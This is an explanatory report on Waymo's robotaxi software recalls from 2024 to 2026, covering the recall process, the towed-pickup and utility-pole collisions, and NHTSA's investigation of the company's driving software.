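# Waymo's software recalls and what they show about correcting AI systems already in use

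## How a recall works when the product is driving software

Waymo is an American company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, that runs driverless taxis passengers hail through an app. It served 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Its fleet had 4,488 cars in late November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

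These cars cover roughly four million miles a week without a human driver. Waymo gave that figure in spring 2026, and it agrees with the company's running totals of more than 220 million miles through March (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million through June (Waymo). Both totals cover only five areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta), so the true weekly figure is probably higher. In California alone, the cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data described in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

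Between February 2024 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least eight safety recalls of the software that drives its cars. In a recall, a company formally notifies the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects, that a product has a safety defect, and provides a remedy. Waymo's remedy was a new version of the software, a corrected map, or a limit on where and when the cars could drive, and none of the cars had to go back to a dealer's workshop.

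### The parts of the driving software

Waymo and its regulators use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. Most of the recalls concern what Waymo calls its 5th generation ADS.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane and a cyclist is coming up behind it. The software's perception stage turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a cyclist moving at 12 miles an hour. The prediction stage forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will very probably swing out around the van. The planning stage then sets the car's own path and speed, in this case braking gently and leaving the cyclist room. The software repeats this cycle many times a second. It also uses a map, prepared in advance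 by Waymo, of things that rarely change, such as lane boundaries, curbs and stop signs.

Different errors can cause the same collision. The software may fail to detect a cyclist, or it may detect the cyclist but wrongly predict that they will wait behind a van. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes two collisions with a towed pickup truck to a prediction error. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes a collision with a utility pole to a perception fault combined with a gap in the map.

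Waymo's perception and prediction software rests on neural networks, which engineers train on large amounts of recorded driving instead of writing rules for what a cyclist looks like or how cyclists behave. Planning combines trained models with explicit rules and checks, and the map is stored data that staff and software keep up to date. Correcting a line on the map affects only that place, but changing a trained network can alter its output in any situation, including those it used to handle well. Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks behavior that worked before. In the clearest example, the school bus recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the failure to a new prediction method in an August 2025 software release.

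Outsiders can rarely tell exactly which component was at fault. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty or marked it "not reported" in all six recalls from February 2024 to June 2026. The public learns about causes from the description of the defect and the chronology of events, which are sometimes informative but can be as short as a single sentence.

### What the law requires, and what "voluntary" means

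The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 governs recalls. It defines a defect broadly, as any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. It requires a recall when the defect is related to safety, meaning that it exposes the public to an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in them, even if no one has been injured yet. In 1975 a federal appeals court, ruling on General Motors truck wheels that broke, held that a defect exists where there is a "significant number of failures", and that "significant" means more than negligible.

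That test suits wheels better than software, because only some wheels in a batch are bad, while every car on the same software version has the same fault. Waymo therefore enters "100%" as the share of units with the defect in each recall, even though the fault shows up only in rare road situations. Its first recall followed two low-speed contacts with the same towed truck, and its second followed one collision with a pole.

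A good overall safety record does not rule out the need for a recall either, because a car can be safer than a person on average and still do one particular thing dangerously. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where several of the 2026 failures happened. Before the school bus recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and it recalled the software anyway.

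Under the federal rule 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer has five working days to file a recall report after it determines that a safety defect exists. The report gives the number of units, the defect and its risk, a chronology and the remedy. Waymo files as the maker of a piece of equipment, the automated driving system (ADS), and identifies the recalled product by software version or date. For the flooded-roads recall, Waymo made its determination on Friday, April 24, 2026, and NHTSA (2026) recorded the filing on May 1, the last day the rule allowed.

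NHTSA answers a recall filing with a letter that assigns a recall number, and it can ask for more information. It sent its letter on Waymo's first recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a day after the filing and required the company to name the component involved and explain how the recalled systems differed from others. Waymo sent an amended report two days later. Companies amend their reports often enough that the date on a public report can be weeks after the first filing.

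Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, and wrote in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it chose to file "after consultation with NHTSA and our own internal review". This is accurate in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered a recall. Nearly all US vehicle recalls are voluntary in this sense, because manufacturers usually file before the agency issues an order. But a manufacturer must file once it has determined that a safety defect exists, and filing late can bring civil penalties. A company also can't avoid this duty by putting off the determination indefinitely, as a federal court ruled in 1983 in a case involving General Motors. Waymo acknowledged its duty to file when it said it submitted its first recall report "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

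A manufacturer has more discretion earlier, when it judges whether a behavior is a defect. NHTSA can press its view at that point. Waymo spoke with the agency about the towed truck on five days and decided to recall on the last of them.

### How NHTSA learns of failures and investigates them

The agency's main source is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires companies that operate automated driving systems to report crashes. A third amendment took effect in mid-June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag or a struck pedestrian. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds about $1,000. This record is still much fuller than the one for human drivers, who by NHTSA's estimate fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

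But the order covers crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives down a closed freeway lane without hitting anything does not trigger a report, and Waymo recorded no collisions in the recalls for either behavior. For such behavior, NHTSA depends on complaints, police citations, news coverage and whatever the company discloses. This is a large gap, because a regulator would want to know about near misses with children or road workers before a crash happens.

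When a pattern looks serious, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. It sends the manufacturer an information request, which the company must answer. The questions can be broad. In the school bus case, NHTSA asked about passing a bus at any time while its stop arm was out, and about passing one that was only getting ready to load children. The staff may then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed technical work. If they find a defect, the agency asks for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can issue a formal decision and order a recall, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

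Few cases go that far. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, gives a chronology that begins with a preliminary evaluation in May 2024 and ends a year later with Waymo's own decision to recall.

After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports. These track how many units have received the remedy, which is the main concern when owners have to bring cars in, but they are weak evidence of whether the remedy works. NHTSA investigates whether an earlier remedy was adequate through a recall query, and it opened one into Waymo's school bus remedy in November 2026. Most of the violations in question came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

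### Who decides inside Waymo

In Waymo's recall reports, the Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and orders repairs. It took charge of the utility pole collision the day after it happened, and in October 2025 it ordered a hotfix, a release outside the normal schedule, for the school bus failure. It can also limit the roads, weather and other conditions in which the cars may drive themselves, and it restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026.

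The Safety Board decides whether to file a recall, though not always at the first meeting. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the board considered the freeway construction zone failures on June 1, 2026, asked for more data, and decided a week later.

Because the committee can act without waiting for the board, the repair often comes before the recall. In five of the eight cases, every car already had the new software when Waymo filed. The three exceptions, all from 2026, involved flooded roads, freeway construction zones and closed freeway lanes. Waymo filed the flooding recall with an interim remedy, a measure that limits the risk until the final remedy is ready. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes weather-related restrictions and map changes that kept cars away from fast roads likely to flood. The cars otherwise stayed in service.

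Waymo can act this quickly because it owns every car in its fleet, knows which software and map each one carries, and can update them all without anyone else's consent. An ordinary carmaker has to write to its customers, and many of them never bring the car in. Waymo has no outside owners or dealers to notify, so the rules on notifying them have no practical effect. NHTSA's summary of the first recall still says that Waymo updated the software "free of charge", even though Waymo owned the cars.

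### Five dates for comparing the cases

Waymo's chronologies vary in detail, but five dates can be looked for in each.

- **First known event.** The earliest incident that Waymo or NHTSA has tied to the failure. Sometimes Waymo identifies it only in hindsight. The first school bus event, on September 22, 2025, brought no citation, and Waymo recognized its significance later.
- **First protective step.** The first measure that lowered the risk on the road, whether or not it corrected the software. Keeping the cars off freeways counts.
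- **First repaired car.** The day the remedy started to reach the fleet.
- **Last repaired car.** The day every affected car had it. Waymo usually releases software in increments, so for a while repaired and unrepaired cars are on the road together.
- **Decision to recall.** The day the Safety Board decided, as distinct from the day Waymo filed.

An interim remedy counts as a protective step rather than a repair, so the recall involving closed freeway lanes has no repair dates yet. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed in November 2026.

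### The eight recalls

| Month filed | Failure | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mispredicted the path of a pickup truck towed at an angle | 444 |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded, higher-speed roads | 3,791 |
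| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The June 2026 recall was at least Waymo's sixth, since NHTSA's files contain five earlier ones, though some press reports called it the fourth. The figures in the last column mostly reflect the size of the fleet rather than the severity of the fault, because a software fault is normally present in every driverless car running that software. The fleet grew about tenfold between the first recall and the last.

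## The towed pickup truck, December 2023

Waymo's first recall, number 24E-013, covered 444 cars and followed two collisions in Phoenix on the morning of December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center left-turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup in the same way.

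Waymo reported both crashes to NHTSA, and the *NHTSA SGO crash report* from the robotaxi tracker Platform Aeronaut reproduces its filings. They record the crashes at 11:25 and 11:27 a.m. in Phoenix, although Waymo's recall report described them as "several minutes" apart. The first Waymo car was heading south at 35 miles an hour, and the second was heading east at 23 miles an hour and approaching an intersection. Despite these speeds, the impacts were mild because the tow truck was going the same way at nearly the same speed. Neither Waymo car had a passenger and nobody was hurt, but every vehicle involved in the contacts had some damage.

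### Why the pickup stayed at an angle

An ordinary trailer swings back into line after a turn, because its wheels point along its body and can only roll that way. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) gives a standard equation for this. When the towing vehicle drives straight, it reduces to:

dθ/dt = −(v/L) · sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the trailer and the towing vehicle, v is the speed, and L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. The minus sign means the angle keeps shrinking. If v is 30 feet per second (about 20 miles an hour) and L is 12 feet, an angle of 20 degrees halves in about 0.3 seconds and is under two degrees after one second.

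The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it did not behave like this. A truck towed backwards usually has its rear wheels in the air and its front wheels, which steer, on the road. Toyota's *Towing*, a page from an owner's manual, warns against towing from the rear with the engine switched off, because the steering lock isn't strong enough to hold the front wheels straight. It recommends putting a dolly under them. Waymo wrote in the recall report that the rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied", but it did not name the pickup's make or explain why its wheels had turned.

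If the wheels are turned by an angle δ, the same geometry gives:

dθ/dt = −(v/L) · sin(θ − δ) / cos δ

The angle now settles at δ instead of zero. With its wheels turned 20 degrees, the pickup stays 20 degrees askew for as long as someone tows it, while its wheels roll straight ahead. The crash reports fit this well. The tow truck turned from south to east between the two collisions, and the pickup still stuck out to the right afterwards. An ordinary trailer would have straightened within a second or two of the turn.

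### How the forecast went wrong

In its blog post Waymo attributed the prediction error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, and it reported no failure to detect either. (The CNN reporter Valdes-Dapena, in *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*, wrote that the cars misinterpreted what their cameras were seeing, which sounds more like a perception fault. Waymo's own documents don't support that.)

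Waymo hasn't published the forecast or the method behind it. But cars nearly always move in the direction they face, so that direction is a natural basis for a forecast. *Visual Perception System for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a very simple version, unrelated to Waymo's system, in which a detector estimates which way each object faces and the program extends the object's path along that line.

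This example, with invented numbers, shows how that goes wrong. The tow truck and the pickup are moving at 30 feet per second. The pickup is angled 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and its trailing end covers 4 feet of the lane in which a Waymo car is approaching. Its other end is hitched to the tow truck, ahead and to the left, so its body points forward and to the left.

A program that takes this line as the direction of travel splits the pickup's speed into 28 feet per second forward (30 × cos 20°) and 10 feet per second to the left (30 × sin 20°). It predicts that the pickup will be out of the Waymo car's lane in 0.4 seconds and 10 feet further left after one second. The pickup actually moves 30 feet forward in that second and not at all to the left, so 4 feet of it stay in the lane.

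If the Waymo car is 30 feet behind the pickup and moving at 36 feet per second, it will reach the pickup in five seconds. The forecast shows the lane clear long before then, so it doesn't cause the planning stage to brake.

If the program bases each new forecast on the pickup's current angle, fresh sensor readings won't correct the error. The software repeats its cycle many times a second, and each reading shows the pickup still in the lane, but each forecast again has it leaving in 0.4 seconds. Such a forecast comes true almost at once for a car changing lanes or a normal trailer coming out of a turn, but never for this pickup. This is probably why Waymo used "persistent" or "persistently" for both conditions in its definition of the defect: the towed vehicle stays at an angle, and it keeps failing to track behind the towing vehicle.

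In this example, the forecast has to stay wrong until just before contact to cause a crash. The Waymo car is closing on the pickup at only 6 feet per second, so with moderate braking (10 feet per second per second) it would match the pickup's speed before the gap shrank by two feet.

A program that treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer would make much the same mistake, because it would predict that the pickup would swing back into line and out of the lane. Waymo's description is consistent with either version.

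### What Waymo left out about the cause

In the recall report, Waymo left the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". It didn't give a cause in the amended version either, though NHTSA's request for more detail hadn't mentioned the cause. The only detail Waymo gave about the remedy was that a new software release contained it.

The fault may have come from training data with too few tows like this one, from a rule that assumed towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front, or from a particular software release. The recall covers systems produced from March 17, 2022, so the fault could have been present for 21 months before anyone encountered it. Outsiders can't tell whether the repair works for towed vehicles in general or only for those towed at this kind of angle.

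Waymo's competitor Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, had been more open about a similar fault nine months earlier. On March 23, 2023, one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the front section would keep moving and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023.

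Both companies' software wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle made of two connected parts. An engineer elsewhere could work out from Cruise's report which assumption had failed and test for it. Waymo's report describes the road situation well but does not explain the fault in the software.

### From the collisions to the recall

| Date | Event | Days since the collisions |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2023 | Two collisions; Waymo informs Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety | 0 |
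| December 15 | Waymo discusses the collisions with NHTSA | 4 |
| December 20 | New software starts to reach the fleet; another talk with NHTSA | 9 |
| January 12, 2024 | Last car updated | 32 |
| January 17 and February 5 | Further talks with NHTSA | 37 and 56 |
| February 7 | Fifth talk with NHTSA; Safety Board decides to recall | 58 |
| February 13 | Waymo files the recall report | 64 |

(In the recall report Waymo dated the board's decision to 2023, which is evidently a misprint.)

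Waymo referred the collisions to its Field Safety process. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company treats higher risks as urgent and can address lesser ones more slowly. Waymo rated this situation as exceptionally rare and the collisions as low in severity, but still ordered an expedited update. That was cautious, and nine days is fast for finding and repairing a prediction fault and testing the repair.

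Waymo reported no protective step, such as keeping cars away from tow trucks or pausing service, before it began repairing cars on December 20. Every car kept the fault for nine days, and a shrinking part of the fleet kept it for another 23. Cruise had updated all 300 of its cars two days after its bus collision. Waymo's slower release may have been safer, because an update can introduce new faults, but Waymo didn't explain the pace.

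### Why Waymo recalled software it had already replaced

No Waymo car was still running the old software when the company filed. But the law requires a recall filing even for a defect that the manufacturer has already repaired, and NHTSA had said so before. In October 2021 it asked Tesla why the company had filed no recall when it updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software over the internet to better recognize parked emergency vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), the agency wrote that a manufacturer whose update mitigates a safety defect must "timely file an accompanying recall notice". Otherwise a company that can update its fleet remotely could repair dangerous faults without the public finding out.

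It is less clear why Waymo treated this fault as a safety defect at all, since the company said further analysis had confirmed that the collisions were mild and that its cars would almost never encounter a vehicle towed this way.

Waymo explained the decision differently in its two documents. In the blog post, it presented the recall as a way to inform the public about an update and wrote that, based on its own analysis and its consultations with NHTSA, it had concluded that a report "would be appropriate". In the more formal recall report, it wrote that it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA" and that the Safety Board had found a report warranted "due to the unique characteristics of these collisions". It did not specify the points or the characteristics. The most obvious candidate for a unique characteristic is that two cars hit the same truck.

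NHTSA probably pushed for a recall, though neither document shows that it asked for one. Three of the five talks took place after Waymo had repaired every car, the board decided on the day of the last talk, and Waymo's risk analysis, taken alone, weighed against a recall. In a more routine case, the company could have updated the software without a recall.

### Identical cars, identical error

As far as the public record shows, two Waymo cars approached this truck from behind and both hit it. They were running software with the same fault, so after the first collision, any other Waymo car that approached the pickup in the same way was likely to hit it too. If one human driver misjudges an oddly towed truck, that is little evidence that the next will, because drivers differ in eyesight, habits and experience.

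Something outside the cars has to stop such a run. The tow truck driver could have pulled over. Waymo could have paused its Phoenix cars, or told those nearby to keep clear of the truck. But its recall report, blog post and crash reports describe no stop or warning between the two contacts. Two minutes is very little time for a person to notice a minor bump, see that the software was at fault and act on it. Pausing a whole city's fleet after every scrape would strand many passengers, often over a collision that someone else caused. An automatic warning to cars within a mile or so would disrupt service much less, and would have had a decent chance of preventing the 11:27 collision.

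*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyzes the general problem mathematically, for AI agents in finance that share one underlying model. As a fleet of these agents grows, their individual mistakes average out, but a fault in the shared model does not. The paper proposes dividing the fleet into segments and using different models. In its worst case, a bad update or an attack strikes every agent at once. Robotaxis are in a somewhat better position because a prediction fault does harm only when a car meets the situation that triggers it, so the collisions come one at a time and the company has a chance to step in. This chance is smaller when many cars use the same road, as in 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove into a single freeway closure.

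Larger fleets also meet rare situations more often. Valdes-Dapena pointed out that unusual situations come up fairly often when cars drive millions of miles. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, with one known tow of this kind. If that is roughly the true rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet such a tow about every two and a half weeks, though a single event is a very weak basis for estimating a rate. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns a towed vehicle, which is mildly reassuring about the repair.

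In June 2024, during a wider investigation of Waymo's driving, NHTSA asked the company which incident-response processes could lead it to ground its fleet (*Information Request ID PE24016-2*, 2024). For each incident under investigation, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had grounded any car afterwards and what it had done about its other cars. The agency also asked how the software handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as objects towed in a trailer.

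## The utility pole, May 2024

Waymo's second recall, number 24E-049, covered 672 cars and followed a single collision in Phoenix, where a car hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles an hour in clear weather. The pole was stationary, unlike the towed pickup, which had been moving oddly.

The crash happened at 11:47 a.m. on Tuesday, May 21, 2024. According to Waymo's crash filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7794* (2024), the car was heading north down an alley when its front hit a pole on the right-hand side. The alley is downtown, near 7th Avenue and Roosevelt Street, according to 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*. The car was empty and on its way to pick up Jericka Mitchell, a visitor who wanted to try the service and heard the crash while she waited. TechCrunch (2024), citing local reports, described wooden poles at road level along both sides of the alley,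 with yellow lines around them marking a path for vehicles.

Nobody was hurt. Phoenix police called the damage to the car minor, while Valdes-Dapena (2024), in *Waymo recalls driverless cars*, called it severe. The car needed a tow, so Waymo had to file a crash report with NHTSA within days.

At 8 miles an hour a car covers about 12 feet per second, and with moderate braking (10 feet per second per second) it can stop in about seven feet. So the car very probably had time to avoid the pole. Waymo says the car hit the pole because its software didn't treat the pole as something to avoid.

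### Four conditions

In the recall report, Waymo listed four conditions and wrote that a collision could occur only when all of them held:

1. The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over next to it.
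4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo didn't define a hard road edge in the report. *Road Edge*, a documentation page for py123d, a programming library that follows Waymo's map specification, describes a road edge as a physical boundary of the road, such as one that separates the car from other traffic. On most streets the curb is that boundary and the poles stand behind it, so the software wouldn't normally plan a path through them. This alley had no curb. Valdes-Dapena explained that the road surface in such an alley runs from the buildings on one side to those on the other, with the poles standing in it. With no edge on the map, the software treated the ground around the pole as space where the car could drive and possibly stop.

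The fourth condition is a matter of luck. If someone had left a trash bin beside the pole, the car would probably have steered around the bin and missed the pole.

### What a damage score is for

Waymo didn't explain the damage score either, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a contact would do. A driverless car needs some estimate like this because it should drive over many of the things it meets on the road. It should brake for a brick but not for a paper bag, because braking hard unnecessarily could cause the car behind to hit it.

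Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, described one way to make the distinction. This is a Waymo patent application, first filed in 2016, so it shows the purpose of such a system and not what the cars were running in 2024. The method works in steps:

- The program removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from the list of detected objects, because the car must never drive over them.
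- It also removes objects that are away from the car's path or already on the map, and objects that are clearly too tall (about bumper height) or too sharp to drive over.
- A trained classifier judges whatever is left. Its training examples come from watching traffic: if vehicles drove over an object, it counts as drivable, and if they steered around it, it doesn't.
- The classifier gives a probability that the object is safe to drive over, and the car carries on only if that number is above a threshold. The inventors suggest 0.9 as an example, or 0.8 for a low object that can pass between the wheels.

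The threshold reflects a judgment about costs. Suppose that steering around an object costs *c*, hitting a solid object costs *C*, and the object is harmless with probability *p*. Driving on then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is lower than *c* only when:

*p* > 1 − *c*/*C*

With a threshold of 0.9, *C* is ten times *c*, meaning the car treats hitting something solid as ten times as bad as an unnecessary swerve. For a utility pole the ratio should be far higher, so the car should need to be almost certain the object is harmless before it drives on.

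A strict threshold helps when the software is uncertain, but it doesn't catch errors the software makes with high confidence. A low damage score for a utility pole looks like that kind of error.

In the patent application, a height check should keep a utility pole from reaching the classifier, because the pole is much taller than a bumper. So either the 2024 software had no such check, or the check failed on this pole. Waymo hasn't said which.

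### Two repairs

Since all four conditions had to hold, Waymo could have prevented a repeat by removing any one of them. It addressed two, with a software update to improve the cars' response to poles and a map update that put a hard road edge between poles and the drivable surface. DeMattia (2024), in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher ‘Damage Score’*, took the software update to raise the damage score for poles. That is the natural reading, although Waymo's description is vaguer.

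| Date (2024) | Event | Days since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Crash; Waymo starts producing map updates | 0 |
| May 22 | Field Safety Committee takes charge of both repairs | 1 |
| May 29 | New software starts to reach the cars | 8 |
| June 3 | Last car has the new software | 13 |
| June 4 | Waymo completes the map update | 14 |
| June 5 | Safety Board decides to recall | 15 |
| June 6 | Every car is using the new map | 16 |
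| June 10 | Waymo files the recall report | 20 |

Waymo didn't explain why it made both repairs, but each covers a weakness in the other. The software update protects the car near any pole, including one that Waymo's mappers missed or that a utility company put up last week. But it could cause a regression elsewhere, so Waymo had to validate it first, and getting it onto the first car took eight days. Adding a line to the map carries no such risk, and the line keeps the car away from the pole whatever score the software gives the pole. However, it helps only where somebody has found the pole and drawn the line, which requires checking many alleys.

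DeMattia reported that Waymo's engineers installed the software at the company's shop, not over the air. That might be why the update took six days to reach 672 cars. The Associated Press (2024) described those cars as the entire fleet, and Waymo defined them as the cars capable of driving with nobody on board.

Waymo reported no interim restriction, such as keeping cars out of alleys or stopping them from pulling over there. The first protective step was therefore either an early map update or the May 29 software. Waymo reported when it produced the map updates but not when cars began receiving them. It gave only the date by which all cars had the final version, so the public can't tell whether any car was safer in the first week.

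This recall was much quicker than the first. The last car was repaired after 16 days instead of 32, and the Safety Board decided after 15 days instead of 58. The chronology lists no discussions with NHTSA before the decision, whereas Waymo held five about the towed pickup. One reason may be that poles are common, unlike pickups towed at an angle. Another may be that NHTSA had opened a broad investigation into Waymo's driving eight days before the crash.

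NHTSA added the pole collision to that investigation almost at once. Its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter sent to Waymo on May 23, lists 31 incidents, the last of which is the pole collision. NHTSA cited a YouTube video for it because the agency didn't yet have a crash report number. It asked Waymo for footage of the 30 seconds before each collision, the path the software had planned, and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the crash. The answers were due on June 11, the day after Waymo filed the recall. The letter may well have encouraged a quick decision, but the timing is weak evidence of that, since the five-working-day rule required Waymo to file by June 12 anyway.

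### Whether the map was wrong

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argued that the map was correct, because the whole surface of the alley is drivable apart from the poles. A human driver doesn't need a line on a map to know not to hit a pole. Koopman thought the software was at fault and that changing the map was only a workaround.

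Waymo told Gizmodo that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". In the recall report, it described the map update as a way to ensure that the map met Waymo's own specifications near poles. By that standard the map was faulty, unless Waymo wrote the specification after the crash, which is unclear from the report. The Safety Board placed the defect in the combination of software and map, and Waymo listed the map as a separate component of the recalled product.

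Koopman is right that the software's misjudgment of the pole matters more than the fault in the map. If the software judges poles correctly, the car can manage with a poor map, but if it relies on the map to avoid them, it could hit any pole the mappers missed. The map fix was still worth making because Waymo couldn't be sure that its new software would score every pole correctly, and the second layer of protection was easy to add.

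### Why testing didn't find it

Koopman mainly criticized what happened before the crash. He asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing, so that Waymo learned of it from a collision that might have been worse in other circumstances. The last point is fair because Waymo gave the pullover only as an example of how a pole could end up in the car's path, and didn't limit the defect to low speeds.

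Koopman also suggested why the fault had stayed hidden. The car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, but it pulled over toward a pole that stood in what looked like a safe place to stop. In ordinary driving, poles are not in the car's path, so a wrong score has no effect on what the car does, and a fleet can pass poles for years without revealing the fault. He concluded that companies have to test every mode of operation, especially the unusual ones.

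But a taxi pulls over at least twice on every ride, to pick up the passenger and to drop them off. This strengthens the criticism, because a test program for a taxi service should include many pullovers, some of them next to poles without a curb in between.

The lapse was worse if many poles had low scores. Koopman believed that the car had correctly recognized the utility pole, but that its software treated hitting any utility pole as acceptable. He speculated that somebody had set the low score by hand for the whole category. If so, a single simulation with a pole in the car's path would have exposed the error.

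Waymo's list of conditions is weak evidence the other way. If every pole had a low score, the second condition would always have been true and Waymo would have had little reason to include it. Perhaps the software scored most poles correctly but got some wrong, for example because of their shape or surroundings. (The list also covers "pole-like" objects, though, so the scores may have varied by type of object and still been wrong for every utility pole.) Occasional errors are harder to catch with a few staged tests, but Waymo could have looked for them without a collision by searching its recorded drives for poles with low scores. It may have done this before or after the crash, but the recall report contains nothing about testing except the statement that the software update was "fully-validated".

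Waymo's fullest public explanation came from its spokesperson Katherine Barna, who told TechCrunch that in certain situations the cars had an "insufficient ability to avoid collisions with on-road narrow, permanent objects". She said the company had started working on the problem immediately. Her explanation describes the fault but doesn't answer Koopman's question.

DeMattia wondered which other objects had low damage scores, and NHTSA requested information that would help answer this. In a letter dated June 11, the day after the recall filing, it asked for every test and simulation related to contacts with stationary objects, along with the causes and failure mechanisms. It also asked for each relevant design change since March 2020, the reason for it, and the software version it replaced. Companies can ask the agency to keep such material confidential. NHTSA later cited the pole recall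 among its reasons for closing the investigation, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

Waymo's cars have continued to misjudge some objects in the road. In November 2024, one drove over a rock in the center of its lane in Phoenix, which struck the car's underside, according to a crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. The next month, a car in Culver City, California, hit a piece of debris at 15 miles an hour. The debris lodged in a front wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on, according to another report on Platform Aeronaut. Like the pole crash, both cases involved the basic problem of deciding what a car can safely drive over.

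A closer match is Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15670*, from June 2026. It describes a Waymo car that was dropping off a passenger in a Phoenix parking lot when it reversed into a stall at 1 mile an hour and touched a pole with its rear end. The car could just as easily have misjudged the distance as given the pole a low damage score.

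## Gates, chains and the federal investigation of 2024 to 2025

NHTSA opened its broad investigation of Waymo on May 13, 2024, eight days before the utility pole crash, and closed it on July 25, 2025 without further action. During the investigation, Waymo filed its third recall, number 25E-034, which covered 1,212 cars whose software could cause them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the notice that opened the preliminary evaluation, lists 22 incidents, of which 17 were crashes and five were cases in which a Waymo car may have broken a traffic law. Waymo had reported the crashes under the Standing General Order. None involved another driver, and the agency knew of no injuries. The cars hit things such as gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency learned of the other five cases from public sources. They included cars that drove in the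 opposing lane towards oncoming traffic or entered construction zones.

The agency set out to examine how well the software responds to traffic control devices, such as signs, signals and cones, and how well it avoids stationary or "semi-stationary" objects, such as gates. According to Fortune (2024), this was at least the fourth investigation in a month into vehicles that do some or all of the driving, and the agency seemed to be getting more aggressive.

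### What NHTSA asked for

Ten days later the list had grown to 31 incidents. Three of the nine additions were crashes that Waymo had reported, and the other six came from social media. For all 11 incidents on the list that didn't come from a crash report, NHTSA linked to Reddit, X, YouTube or Instagram. The regulator was relying heavily on bystanders to record dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash. One video, from the day the investigation opened, showed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. A post described cars that blocked the road or stopped among the cones near a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco.

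In the same letter, NHTSA said it was concerned because several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", and some incidents happened close to pedestrians or other road users. The agency also asked for any video of remote assistance, in which Waymo staff advise a car from a distance. It warned that an incomplete or late answer could cost Waymo up to $27,168 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $136 million.

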